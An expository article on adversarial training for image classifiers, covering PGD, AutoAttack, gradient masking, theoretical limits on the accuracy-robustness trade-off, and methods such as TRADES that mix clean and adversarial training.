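# Gradient projection and other ways of combining natural and adversarial training

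## What is adversarial training, and what does it cost in ordinary accuracy?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts images into fixed classes such as cats and trucks. Training gradually adjusts millions of numbers in the network, called weights, until the network labels a large set of example images correctly. A network trained on ordinary images (natural training) can become very accurate and still be easy to fool. Someone who knows the weights can make the network mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

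Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, produces altered images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The network becomes much harder to fool but makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a specified attack is allowed to alter them. Several methods try to recover clean accuracy by mixing natural training into adversarial training.

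### The attack budget

An attack can change an image by at most a fixed amount ε, called its budget, because without a limit it could replace a cat with a truck. Formally, if $x$ is an image of class $c$ and the network gives class $k$ the score $g_k$, then $z$ is an adversarial example when a class other than $c$ has the highest score at $z$ and the distance between $x$ and $z$ is at most ε.

Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Three measures of the distance between an original image and its altered version are common. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024), which introduced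 gradient projection between natural and adversarial training, uses the customary CIFAR-10 limits of 8/255 in l∞, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1.

These budgets allow different attacks. With 8/255 in l∞, an attack can shift each of the 3,072 numbers by about 3% of its range. With 12 in l1, it can flip twelve numbers from 0 to 1 but must leave the other 3,060 unchanged. The first change has an l1 norm of about 96, far over the l1 budget, and the second is far over the l∞ budget. A network can therefore withstand one attack and fail against the other, so Jiang and Singh also report union accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all three kinds of attack.

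### The min-max problem and one training step

A network's logits are the scores it gives the classes. The formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class gets a probability of about 0.67. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. It is near zero when $p_y$ is close to 1 and grows as $p_y$ falls toward 0.

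Natural training looks for weights θ that make the average loss $L$ small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the same problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes δ within the budget. The inner part looks for the change that raises the loss most, and the outer part looks for weights that keep even this worst loss low. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps on the image:

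$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

On CIFAR-10, with colour values from 0 to 255, they used a budget of 8 and a step size α of 2. One training step goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Compute how the loss would respond to a small change in every colour value, and move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
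3. Clip any value that is now more than 8 away from the original. This is the projection Π.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has made seven moves.
5. Hold the altered images fixed, compute how the loss responds to each weight, and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

Each move on the image takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a training step of this kind takes roughly eight times as much computation as a step of natural training. Step 5 also needs justification, because the worst-case change depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst-case image is a valid descent direction for the whole min-max problem. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues'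 experiments.

### Comparing two gradients

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. The attack in the procedure above uses the gradient with respect to the image, which has 3,072 entries on CIFAR-10. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which has one entry per weight. Methods that combine natural and adversarial training work with this weight gradient, computed once on the clean images (the clean gradient) and once on their altered versions (the adversarial gradient).

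Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of the clean and adversarial gradients agree. It equals their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). Suppose a network has only two weights and its adversarial gradient is (5, 0). If the clean gradient is (3, 4), the inner product is 15, both lengths are 5, and the cosine similarity is 15/25 = 0.6. A small training step of size η against the adversarial gradient changes the clean loss by −η times the inner product, to a first approximation. The clean loss therefore falls by 15η, and the network improves on ordinary images even though the step used only the adversarial gradient. If the clean gradient is (−3, 4) instead, the similarity is −0.6 and the same step raises the clean loss by 15η. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the gradients'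 lengths, so (30, 40) has the same similarity to (5, 0) as (3, 4) does.

Jiang and Singh extend the comparison from a single step to an epoch, which is a full pass through the training images. They run one epoch of natural training and one of adversarial training from the same starting weights. They treat the total change in the weights from each run as the natural update and the adversarial update, which also have an angle between them.

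### What it costs

In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a WRN-28-4, a residual network 28 layers deep and four times the standard width, on CIFAR-10 using PGD adversarial training with perturbations of up to 8/255. Averaged over three runs, it reached 83.0% clean accuracy and 49.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a strict test. For the same architecture with natural training, *MMA Training* (2018) reports 94.92% clean accuracy, about 12 points higher, but 0.00% robust accuracy even against perturbations half as large.

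The two papers used different training schedules, so the 12 points are approximate. *MMA Training* also contains a series in which only the training budget varies. It measures robust accuracy with a large set of PGD attacks, including some computed on other networks.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 4/255 (%) | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (natural) | 94.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
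| 4/255 | 90.44 | 66.31 | 33.49 |
| 8/255 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 |
| 12/255 | 77.86 | 63.88 | 48.22 |
| 16/255 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 |

Training at the usual budget of 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by just under 10 points. Protection against small changes lowers it by only 4.5 points and gives 66% robust accuracy against them. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 12/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 7 points and raises robust accuracy at 8/255 by less than 2 points. The network trained at 16/255 is worse in every column than the one trained at 8/255.

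Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy across many models and datasets. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with naturally trained networks, matched by architecture wherever possible. On CIFAR-10, the mean loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 points in l∞ and 3.5 points in l2, where the usual budget is a weaker threat. It was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at a budget of 4/255. About half of these matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points and the CIFAR-10 l∞ loss rises slightly, to 7.9. Around a quarter of the CIFAR-10 l∞ models had extra training images, which probably hides part of the loss. These comparisons do not establish whether any such loss is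 unavoidable in principle.

### Why PGD can overstate robustness

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because an attack may fail to find adversarial examples that exist.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace the failures of PGD to two causes. One is the fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others. The other lies in the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the image is

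$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the probability of the correct class, $p_y$, is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0 and the expression nearly vanishes. Scaling up the logits is enough to cause this. Multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0 by 20, for example, doesn't change the network's decision, but it brings the probability of the first class within a few billionths of 1. With still larger logits, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 network, which kept 79.67% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack but only 40.22% under their full set of attacks. Another network's accuracy fell from 89.48% to 0.00%.

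This is gradient masking: the model looks robust because its gradients are useless to the attack, although adversarial examples exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven depended on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. PGD adversarial training was one of the two that did not depend on masking. They also describe five warning signs:

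- An attack with one step succeeds more often than an attack with many.
- Attacks that cannot see the network's gradients do better than attacks that can.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- Some accuracy survives even when the attack has no limit at all.
- A larger attack budget barely lowers the accuracy.

The last two are easy to check from published figures. In *MMA Training*, the accuracy of the network trained at 8/255 falls towards zero, as expected, when the attack budget rises from 4/255 to 32/255 in steps of 4/255. The accuracies are 67.73%, 46.47%, 26.63%, 12.33%, 4.69%, 1.56%, 0.62% and 0.22%. But a small residual network in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a paper on machine learning in voting, kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with a budget of 255/255. That budget lets the attack replace the image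 with any other image, so the only credible accuracy is zero.

The absence of all five signs is weaker evidence. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some cases of masking show none of these signs.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that people who propose a defence don't also choose the attacks used to test it. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

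Two of the four are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They begin with large steps, check at intervals whether at least three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, and otherwise halve the step and resume from the best image so far. One of them uses cross-entropy. The other aims at particular wrong classes and uses a variant of a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

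where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by a constant changes the top and the bottom alike, so large logits no longer hide anything. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients, so masked gradients do not hinder it.

AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the gap exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. Mądry and colleagues' network lost only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack used the same settings for every model, which makes results from different groups comparable. *RobustBench* (2020), the main public leaderboard of robust models, ranks its entries by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*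 (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

How much a training method appears to improve robustness can depend on the attack used to test it. Ye and colleagues compared ExGrad, a method that can subtract part of the clean gradient, with ordinary adversarial training. In one setting, ExGrad raised accuracy from 53.4% to 59.2% under 20-step PGD, but only from 49.1% to 50.0% under AutoAttack.

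Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test, and unusual defences still need attacks designed for them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used such attacks to cut one defence's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. Attack evaluations can also contain errors. An earlier version of their report had wrong results because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the budget.

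### Along the frontier, or beyond it

A plot of clean accuracy against robust accuracy shows each trained network as a point. Some networks, like the one trained at 16/255 in the table above, have lower clean and robust accuracy than another network. The remaining networks form the accuracy-robustness frontier, where neither accuracy can rise unless the other falls.

Many methods have a setting that moves the network along this frontier. TRADES, an established variant of adversarial training, uses a weight β to set how much robustness counts. When Ye and colleagues raised β from 3 to 6 to 9 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.2% to 82.4%, while AutoAttack accuracy rose from 47.5% to 49.5% to 49.9%. A new method that gains two points of clean accuracy and loses two of robust accuracy may therefore have achieved no more than changing such a setting would.

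A new method moves the frontier if it reaches a pair of clean and robust accuracies that older methods cannot reach at any setting. On CIFAR-100, the mildest version of ExGrad scored 57.8% clean and 27.5% under AutoAttack, against 54.0% and 25.8% for a strong baseline. Gains in both accuracies are the right kind of evidence, but the baseline appears at only one setting and might do better at another. A larger network can also raise both accuracies without a new method. In Ye and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training reached 85.7% clean and 51.8% robust accuracy with WRN-34-10, compared with 83.0% and 49.1% with a smaller network. A way of combining natural and adversarial training therefore moves the frontier only if it beats other methods at their best settings, with the same network, data and attack budget.

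## Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Mixing in natural training can restore lost accuracy without reducing robustness only if the loss was avoidable. If no classifier can achieve both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy on the data, mixing can at best trade one for the other. If the loss comes from too few training images, or from training that fails to find the best weights, a better method could raise both. Theorists have argued for each explanation under different assumptions about the data.

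### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which robustness and accuracy provably conflict. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

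With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Natural training therefore relies on the weak features.

If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06 (an l∞ budget of 2η), they can shift each weak feature towards the wrong label. The mean of the average then becomes −0.03y, and the classifier that uses the average is right in about 0.1% of cases. The first feature is too large for this shift to change its sign, so the classifier that uses that feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

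Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier escapes this choice. Against an attacker with at least this budget, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit rises to 38% at 98% clean accuracy, 76% at 96%, and 95% at 95%. A classifier that uses only the first feature reaches this last limit.

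The factor comes from attacked and clean examples that look the same. If the attacker alters an example of class +1 whose first feature is correct, the result has a first feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. A clean example of class −1 whose first feature is wrong looks identical. The classifier can't tell the two apart, even with more training data, so raising its accuracy on one lowers its accuracy on the other. These attacked examples make up 95% of their class and the clean ones 5% of theirs, so each point of clean accuracy gained lowers robust accuracy by 19 points.

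Mixing natural and adversarial training cannot beat this bound. A classifier that chooses at random between the first feature and the average of the weak ones comes within 2.5 points of it, and the probability of each choice determines the balance between natural and adversarial accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues also tried mixed training on real images, with half of every batch clean. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy was 84.72%, against 79.57% for fully adversarial training, but robust accuracy was 37.56% instead of 41.93%. This looks like an unavoidable trade-off, though a poor way of mixing could give the same result on data with no conflict. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, mixing at the smallest l∞ budget did better on both measures, by 0.07 and 0.24 points. Tsipras and colleagues wrote in their conference abstract that an inherent tension exists, but changed this to "may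 exist" in a later version.

### How far apart the classes lie

The proof requires examples from different classes that an attacker can make look alike. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether image datasets contain such examples. For every image, they found the closest training image with a different label, measured in the l∞ norm. The table gives the smallest distances. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

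| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, even the closest two training images of different classes differ by 54 steps, on a scale from 0 to 255, in at least one colour value. An attack may change each value by up to 8 steps, so if an attacker moved both images towards each other, they would still be 38 steps apart in that value.

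Such a gap makes a perfect classifier possible. Suppose the classes lie at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. An image that moves by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so its label stays the same and clean and robust accuracy are both 100%. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict is not intrinsic to image classification. The problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed has no gap, because its first feature sometimes indicates the wrong class and its normal distributions are unbounded.

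I think it's fair to call this an existence proof and little more.

Nobody can build the classifier, because it needs the distance to every possible image of a class, not just to the collected ones. A test image may lie 0.22 from the nearest training image of a wrong class and even farther from the nearest one of its own class. Closer pairs of images from different classes may also exist among uncollected images, although the test sets suggest that they are rare.

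People are not perfectly robust either. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), volunteers classified the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that a leading network had got wrong, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions. Assuming they would have recognised every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%. This suggests a limit on robust accuracy, but such a limit doesn't by itself require clean accuracy to fall.

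In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) estimate a much lower ceiling of 67.49% for certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the classes overlap. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images for which a proof rules out any successful attack. The network in the human study labelled 73.7% of attacked images correctly, which makes so low a ceiling doubtful. It doesn't strictly refute the estimate, because an attack can miss adversarial examples.

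### What remains with perfect knowledge of the data

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, autumn 2026) measures the conflict between accuracy and robustness for a learner who knows the data distribution exactly. It compares the boundary between two classes under the most accurate classifier possible with the boundary under the most robust one. If the classifier can take any shape, the boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart, where ε is the attack budget, or a constant times ε if the accurate boundary is smooth. An earlier bound, of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ in $d$ dimensions, is too loose to be useful for images. With 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 0.01, $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ is 0.9985, while √ε is 0.1.

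A small budget therefore moves the ideal boundary only a little. The loss of clean accuracy depends on how many images lie between the original and shifted boundaries, which the theorem does not measure. The theorem's constant can also grow with the dimension. Morris and colleagues also give a version for finite data, but for images the size of CIFAR-10's and a budget of 8/255, the number of examples required would be thousands of digits long.

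Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, derive an explicit exchange rate. Let r be the attack budget and e the clean error that a classifier may have beyond the unavoidable minimum. For one setting of their assumptions (α = 1/2 and β = 1, which fix how common ambiguous examples are and how smoothly the class probabilities change), the worst-case extra error under attack has the order

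$$\begin{cases} r^{1/2} & e \le r^{3/2} \\ r\,e^{-1/3} & r^{3/2} < e \le r^{3/4} \\ r^{3/4} & e > r^{3/4} \end{cases}$$

once there is enough data to ignore estimation error. Leaving constants aside, take r = 0.01. Allowing 0.1 points of extra clean error gives 10 points of extra error under attack, and allowing 0.8 points gives 5. Beyond about 3 points, giving up more clean accuracy buys nothing.

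This conflict persists even with unlimited data. But the theorem assumes that every point of the input space has at least some minimum probability density, which rules out the gaps that Yang and colleagues measured. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) contains a similar result: outside one special case, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a constant amount even with infinite data. The classes in that result are normal distributions, which overlap. The proofs of a lasting conflict therefore all concern classes that touch or overlap, and the usual image benchmarks appear to have few such cases.

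### Too few training images

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that clean accuracy can fall even when a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust predictor exists. In their example, a predictor outputs the weighted sum of three inputs. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with the correct output 1. Many sets of weights fit this point. Training picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1), much as training a real network favours some solutions over others.

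Suppose we now add (1, 1, 0) as an altered version of the training input. Its correct output is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both points are (½, ½, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct before, is off by ½.

The clean error depends on how strongly each input varies in the test data. Suppose the average square is 1 for the first input and 10 for the second. Natural training then has an error of 1 × 1² = 1. Adding the altered point, which is correctly labelled, raises the error to 1 × ¼ + 10 × ¼ = 2.75. One more training point, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine all three weights and remove the error.

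When data are scarce, combining natural and adversarial training can improve accuracy, but not every combination will. The weights (½, ½, 1) already fit the clean training point perfectly, so adding the clean loss would change nothing. Real networks come close to this. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of the clean training images but only 83.51% of the clean test images. To help, a method has to take something other than the clean loss from natural training, such as the naturally trained network's predictions on new images or, in gradient projection, the direction of its updates.

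Robust self-training first trains a network naturally, then uses it to label a large set of unlabelled images, and finally trains a second network on clean and attacked versions of all the images. In the three-weight example, the unlabelled inputs show that the second input varies most. Among the weights that fit both points, the method chooses those whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to the natural predictor's. These weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1), and their error is about 0.09, compared with 1 for the natural predictor. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for noiseless linear prediction with unlimited unlabelled data, this method never has a higher clean error than natural training, and its robust error equals its clean error.

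On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised the clean accuracy of PGD adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its robust accuracy under a 20-step attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Natural training reached 95.2% clean accuracy, so some loss remained. The natural network's labels for the added images seem to matter as much as the images themselves, since a variant that used the images only to make predictions consistent under attack, without those labels, reached just 83.2% clean accuracy.

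The evidence on how the amount of training data affects clean accuracy is less consistent than the theory. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between natural and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 narrows as the labelled training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there are few images, most clearly on MNIST, but reduces it as the training set grows. These findings can both be true if the gap first widens and then narrows, as Min and colleagues predict for weak attacks.

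Robust classification still needs enough data even when there is a gap between the classes. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) describes cases where the number of examples needed grows with the input dimension for robust accuracy but not for clean accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty to generalisation and emphasises the amount of training data. However, in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026), predictors that fit every training point exactly can become less robust as more points are added, because the fitted function becomes spikier.

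### Limits of the network and of its training

A network may also be too small to represent the robust classifier. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) respond to Yang and colleagues on this point in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. They prove that roughly N × d weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to robustly classify N well-separated training images with d input values each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million weights. But robust accuracy on new images can require a number of weights that grows exponentially with d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes. If the images vary in only k independent ways, the number grows exponentially with k instead.

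If this is what limits current networks, mixing cannot remove the limit, and only a larger or better-suited network can. But the bound is for the worst-case data that satisfy the assumptions, and nobody has shown that photographs are like that.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, found that training can fall far short of what the data allow. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from each of three classes and worked out which images of different classes an attacker could turn into the same picture. From this they calculated the lowest robust error any classifier could have on those images. At an l2 budget where that optimum was close to zero, a large network trained with TRADES did not get its robust error much below 60%, while random guessing would give 67%. Larger networks helped little. Dai and colleagues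 leave open whether the architecture or the optimisation causes the gap. If it is the optimisation, clean gradients might lead the network to weights that adversarial training alone misses, and robust accuracy would then rise on the training images too.

At the usual l∞ budget, fitting the training images is a smaller problem. Under a 10-step PGD attack, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% robust accuracy on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. With TRADES on SVHN (β = 3), dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. With TRADES on CIFAR-10 (β = 6), it raised them by 0.2 and 3.7 points. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered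 robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

These gains were measured with a 10-step attack, which is weak, and might be smaller under AutoAttack. But they required no new images or larger network, which suggests that the original networks had not reached the best possible trade-off between natural and adversarial accuracy. A method that mixes in natural training could also improve both accuracies by reducing overfitting, so a fair comparison needs a baseline that already uses dropout or a similar remedy.

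## What happens when the clean loss is simply added?

The most direct way to mix natural and adversarial training is to compute both losses for every batch and minimise a weighted sum:

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

Setting λ to 0 gives natural training, and setting it to 1 gives purely adversarial training. The gradient of the combined loss is the sum of the clean and adversarial gradients, weighted the same way as the losses. If these gradients are (3, 4) and (5, 0) and λ is ½, the combined gradient is (4, 2), and the training step goes in the opposite direction.

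### From mixed batches to adversarial images alone

The mixture is almost as old as research on adversarial examples in neural networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the MNIST training images and continually replaced part of the pool. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wrote the mixture as a weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses. They weighted the two equally and, since this first guess worked well, tried no other value. Their attack took a single gradient step that moved every pixel by the full budget. On MNIST, a large network's error on clean test images fell from 1.14% to about 0.78%, and the error on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

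Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained on ImageNet with half of each batch replaced by attacked images. Each attacked image had 0.3 times the weight of a clean one, so the attacked images carried 23% of the total weight. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, while accuracy under a one-step attack of size 16/255 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%. Replacing the whole batch lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points and raised accuracy under the attack by only 0.4. Keeping half the images clean seemed the better trade-off, but the robustness did not extend to stronger attacks. Under an iterative attack of the same size, accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for natural training.

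Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean images because they wanted a guarantee that no allowed attack succeeds, which holds for an image if its worst loss within the budget is small. The unaltered image is also within the budget, so its loss can't exceed the worst one, and a separate clean term adds nothing to the guarantee. This reasoning is sound when the adversarial loss gets close to zero. On CIFAR-10 test images that loss stays large, so keeping the clean loss below it doesn't ensure good clean accuracy.

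### What changing the mixture does

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, varied the mixture of clean and attacked images on ImageNet with a 152-layer residual network. They kept all the attacked images in each batch and removed a growing share of the clean ones. The attack had a budget of 16/255 and targeted a random wrong class.

| Clean images kept | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 10 attack steps (%) | Accuracy under 2,000 attack steps (%) |
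|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0 | 56.2 | 20.9 |
| 80% | 77.4 | 56.8 | 20.3 |
| 60% | 75.5 | 54.6 | 15.3 |
| 40% | 73.9 | 54.1 | 29.1 |
| 20% | 68.0 | 54.6 | 32.1 |
| 0% | 62.3 | 52.5 | 39.2 |

The clean images raise clean accuracy by almost 16 points. They don't lower robust accuracy under the 10-step attack, but they roughly halve it under the 2,000-step attack. Even the 20.9% measured at 2,000 steps may be too high, because the accuracy of the network trained with clean images was still falling between 500 and 2,000 steps, while that of the network trained without them had levelled off. A weak attack during training makes the problem worse. When the training attack used 5 steps instead of 30, the fully mixed network had 41.5% accuracy under 10 attack steps and 0.0% under 2,000, while the network trained only on attacked images had 35.9% under 2,000.

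The half-clean batches of Tsipras and colleagues produced a much milder exchange on CIFAR-10.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, replaced the adversarial loss in the sum with a different term. They begin with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a network with a single output f(x), whose sign is the predicted class. The robust error is the share of images that some change within the budget can push to the wrong sign. For each such image, either the network is already wrong before any change, or it is right but the decision boundary lies within the attacker's reach. The two cases exclude each other, so

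$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. A network with 84.2% clean and 49.5% robust accuracy has a natural error of 15.8%, a boundary error of 34.7% and a robust error of 50.5%.

Training cannot minimise these errors directly, because a count of mistakes doesn't change when the weights change slightly. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound each error from above with a smooth loss φ, which falls as its input rises and is at least 1 at zero. For the natural error, the input is f(x)y, which is negative when the prediction is wrong. For the boundary error, the input is f(x)f(x′), where x′ is an allowed image. If the boundary is within reach of x, some x′ has an output of the opposite sign, so f(x)f(x′) is zero or negative and φ is at least 1. The largest φ(f(x)f(x′)) over the allowed images, averaged over x,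 is therefore never below the boundary error. Zhang and colleagues prove that no tighter bound of this kind exists in the worst case over all data distributions, though the bound may still be loose for photographs.

For more than two classes, they use a multi-class loss such as cross-entropy and put a weight β on the boundary term:

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))$$

This step is a heuristic that the two-class proof doesn't cover. The first term of the TRADES loss pulls the clean prediction towards the correct label, and the second pulls the predictions for the clean and attacked images towards each other, whether or not they are correct. The second term is closely related to logit pairing. To find x′, TRADES searches for the image whose prediction differs most from the prediction for x. The search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of x, because at x itself the difference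 is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates between intervals as wide as the attack budget. A perfect classifier has 100% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, because an attack can push any input across a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both. TRADES approaches the perfect classifier as its weight β goes to zero and the constant one as β grows without limit.

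On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues compared three values of β with ordinary adversarial training, using the same network (WRN-28-4) and training schedule:

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 3 | 84.9 ± 1.8 | 47.5 ± 0.3 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.2 ± 0.7 | 49.5 ± 0.1 |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.4 ± 0.3 | 49.9 ± 0.2 |
| Adversarial training | 83.0 ± 0.5 | 49.1 ± 0.2 |

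Raising β from 3 to 6 increases robust accuracy by 2.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points, a drop well within the variation between runs. Raising it from 6 to 9 increases robust accuracy by 0.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8. At β = 6, TRADES has 1.2 points more clean accuracy and 0.4 points more robust accuracy than adversarial training, but its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack is lower, at 52.3% against 53.4%.

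Zhang and colleagues had reported a much larger advantage. Their wider network reached 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network, though the wider network's clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that much of this gap came from differences in training rather than the new loss.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on a sum of clean and adversarial losses, in the style of Kurakin and colleagues. The model reached 85.3% clean accuracy and 45.9% under the 20-step attack. TRADES with β = 1 did better on both measures, at 88.6% and 49.1%, but the paper reports only one setting for the plain sum.

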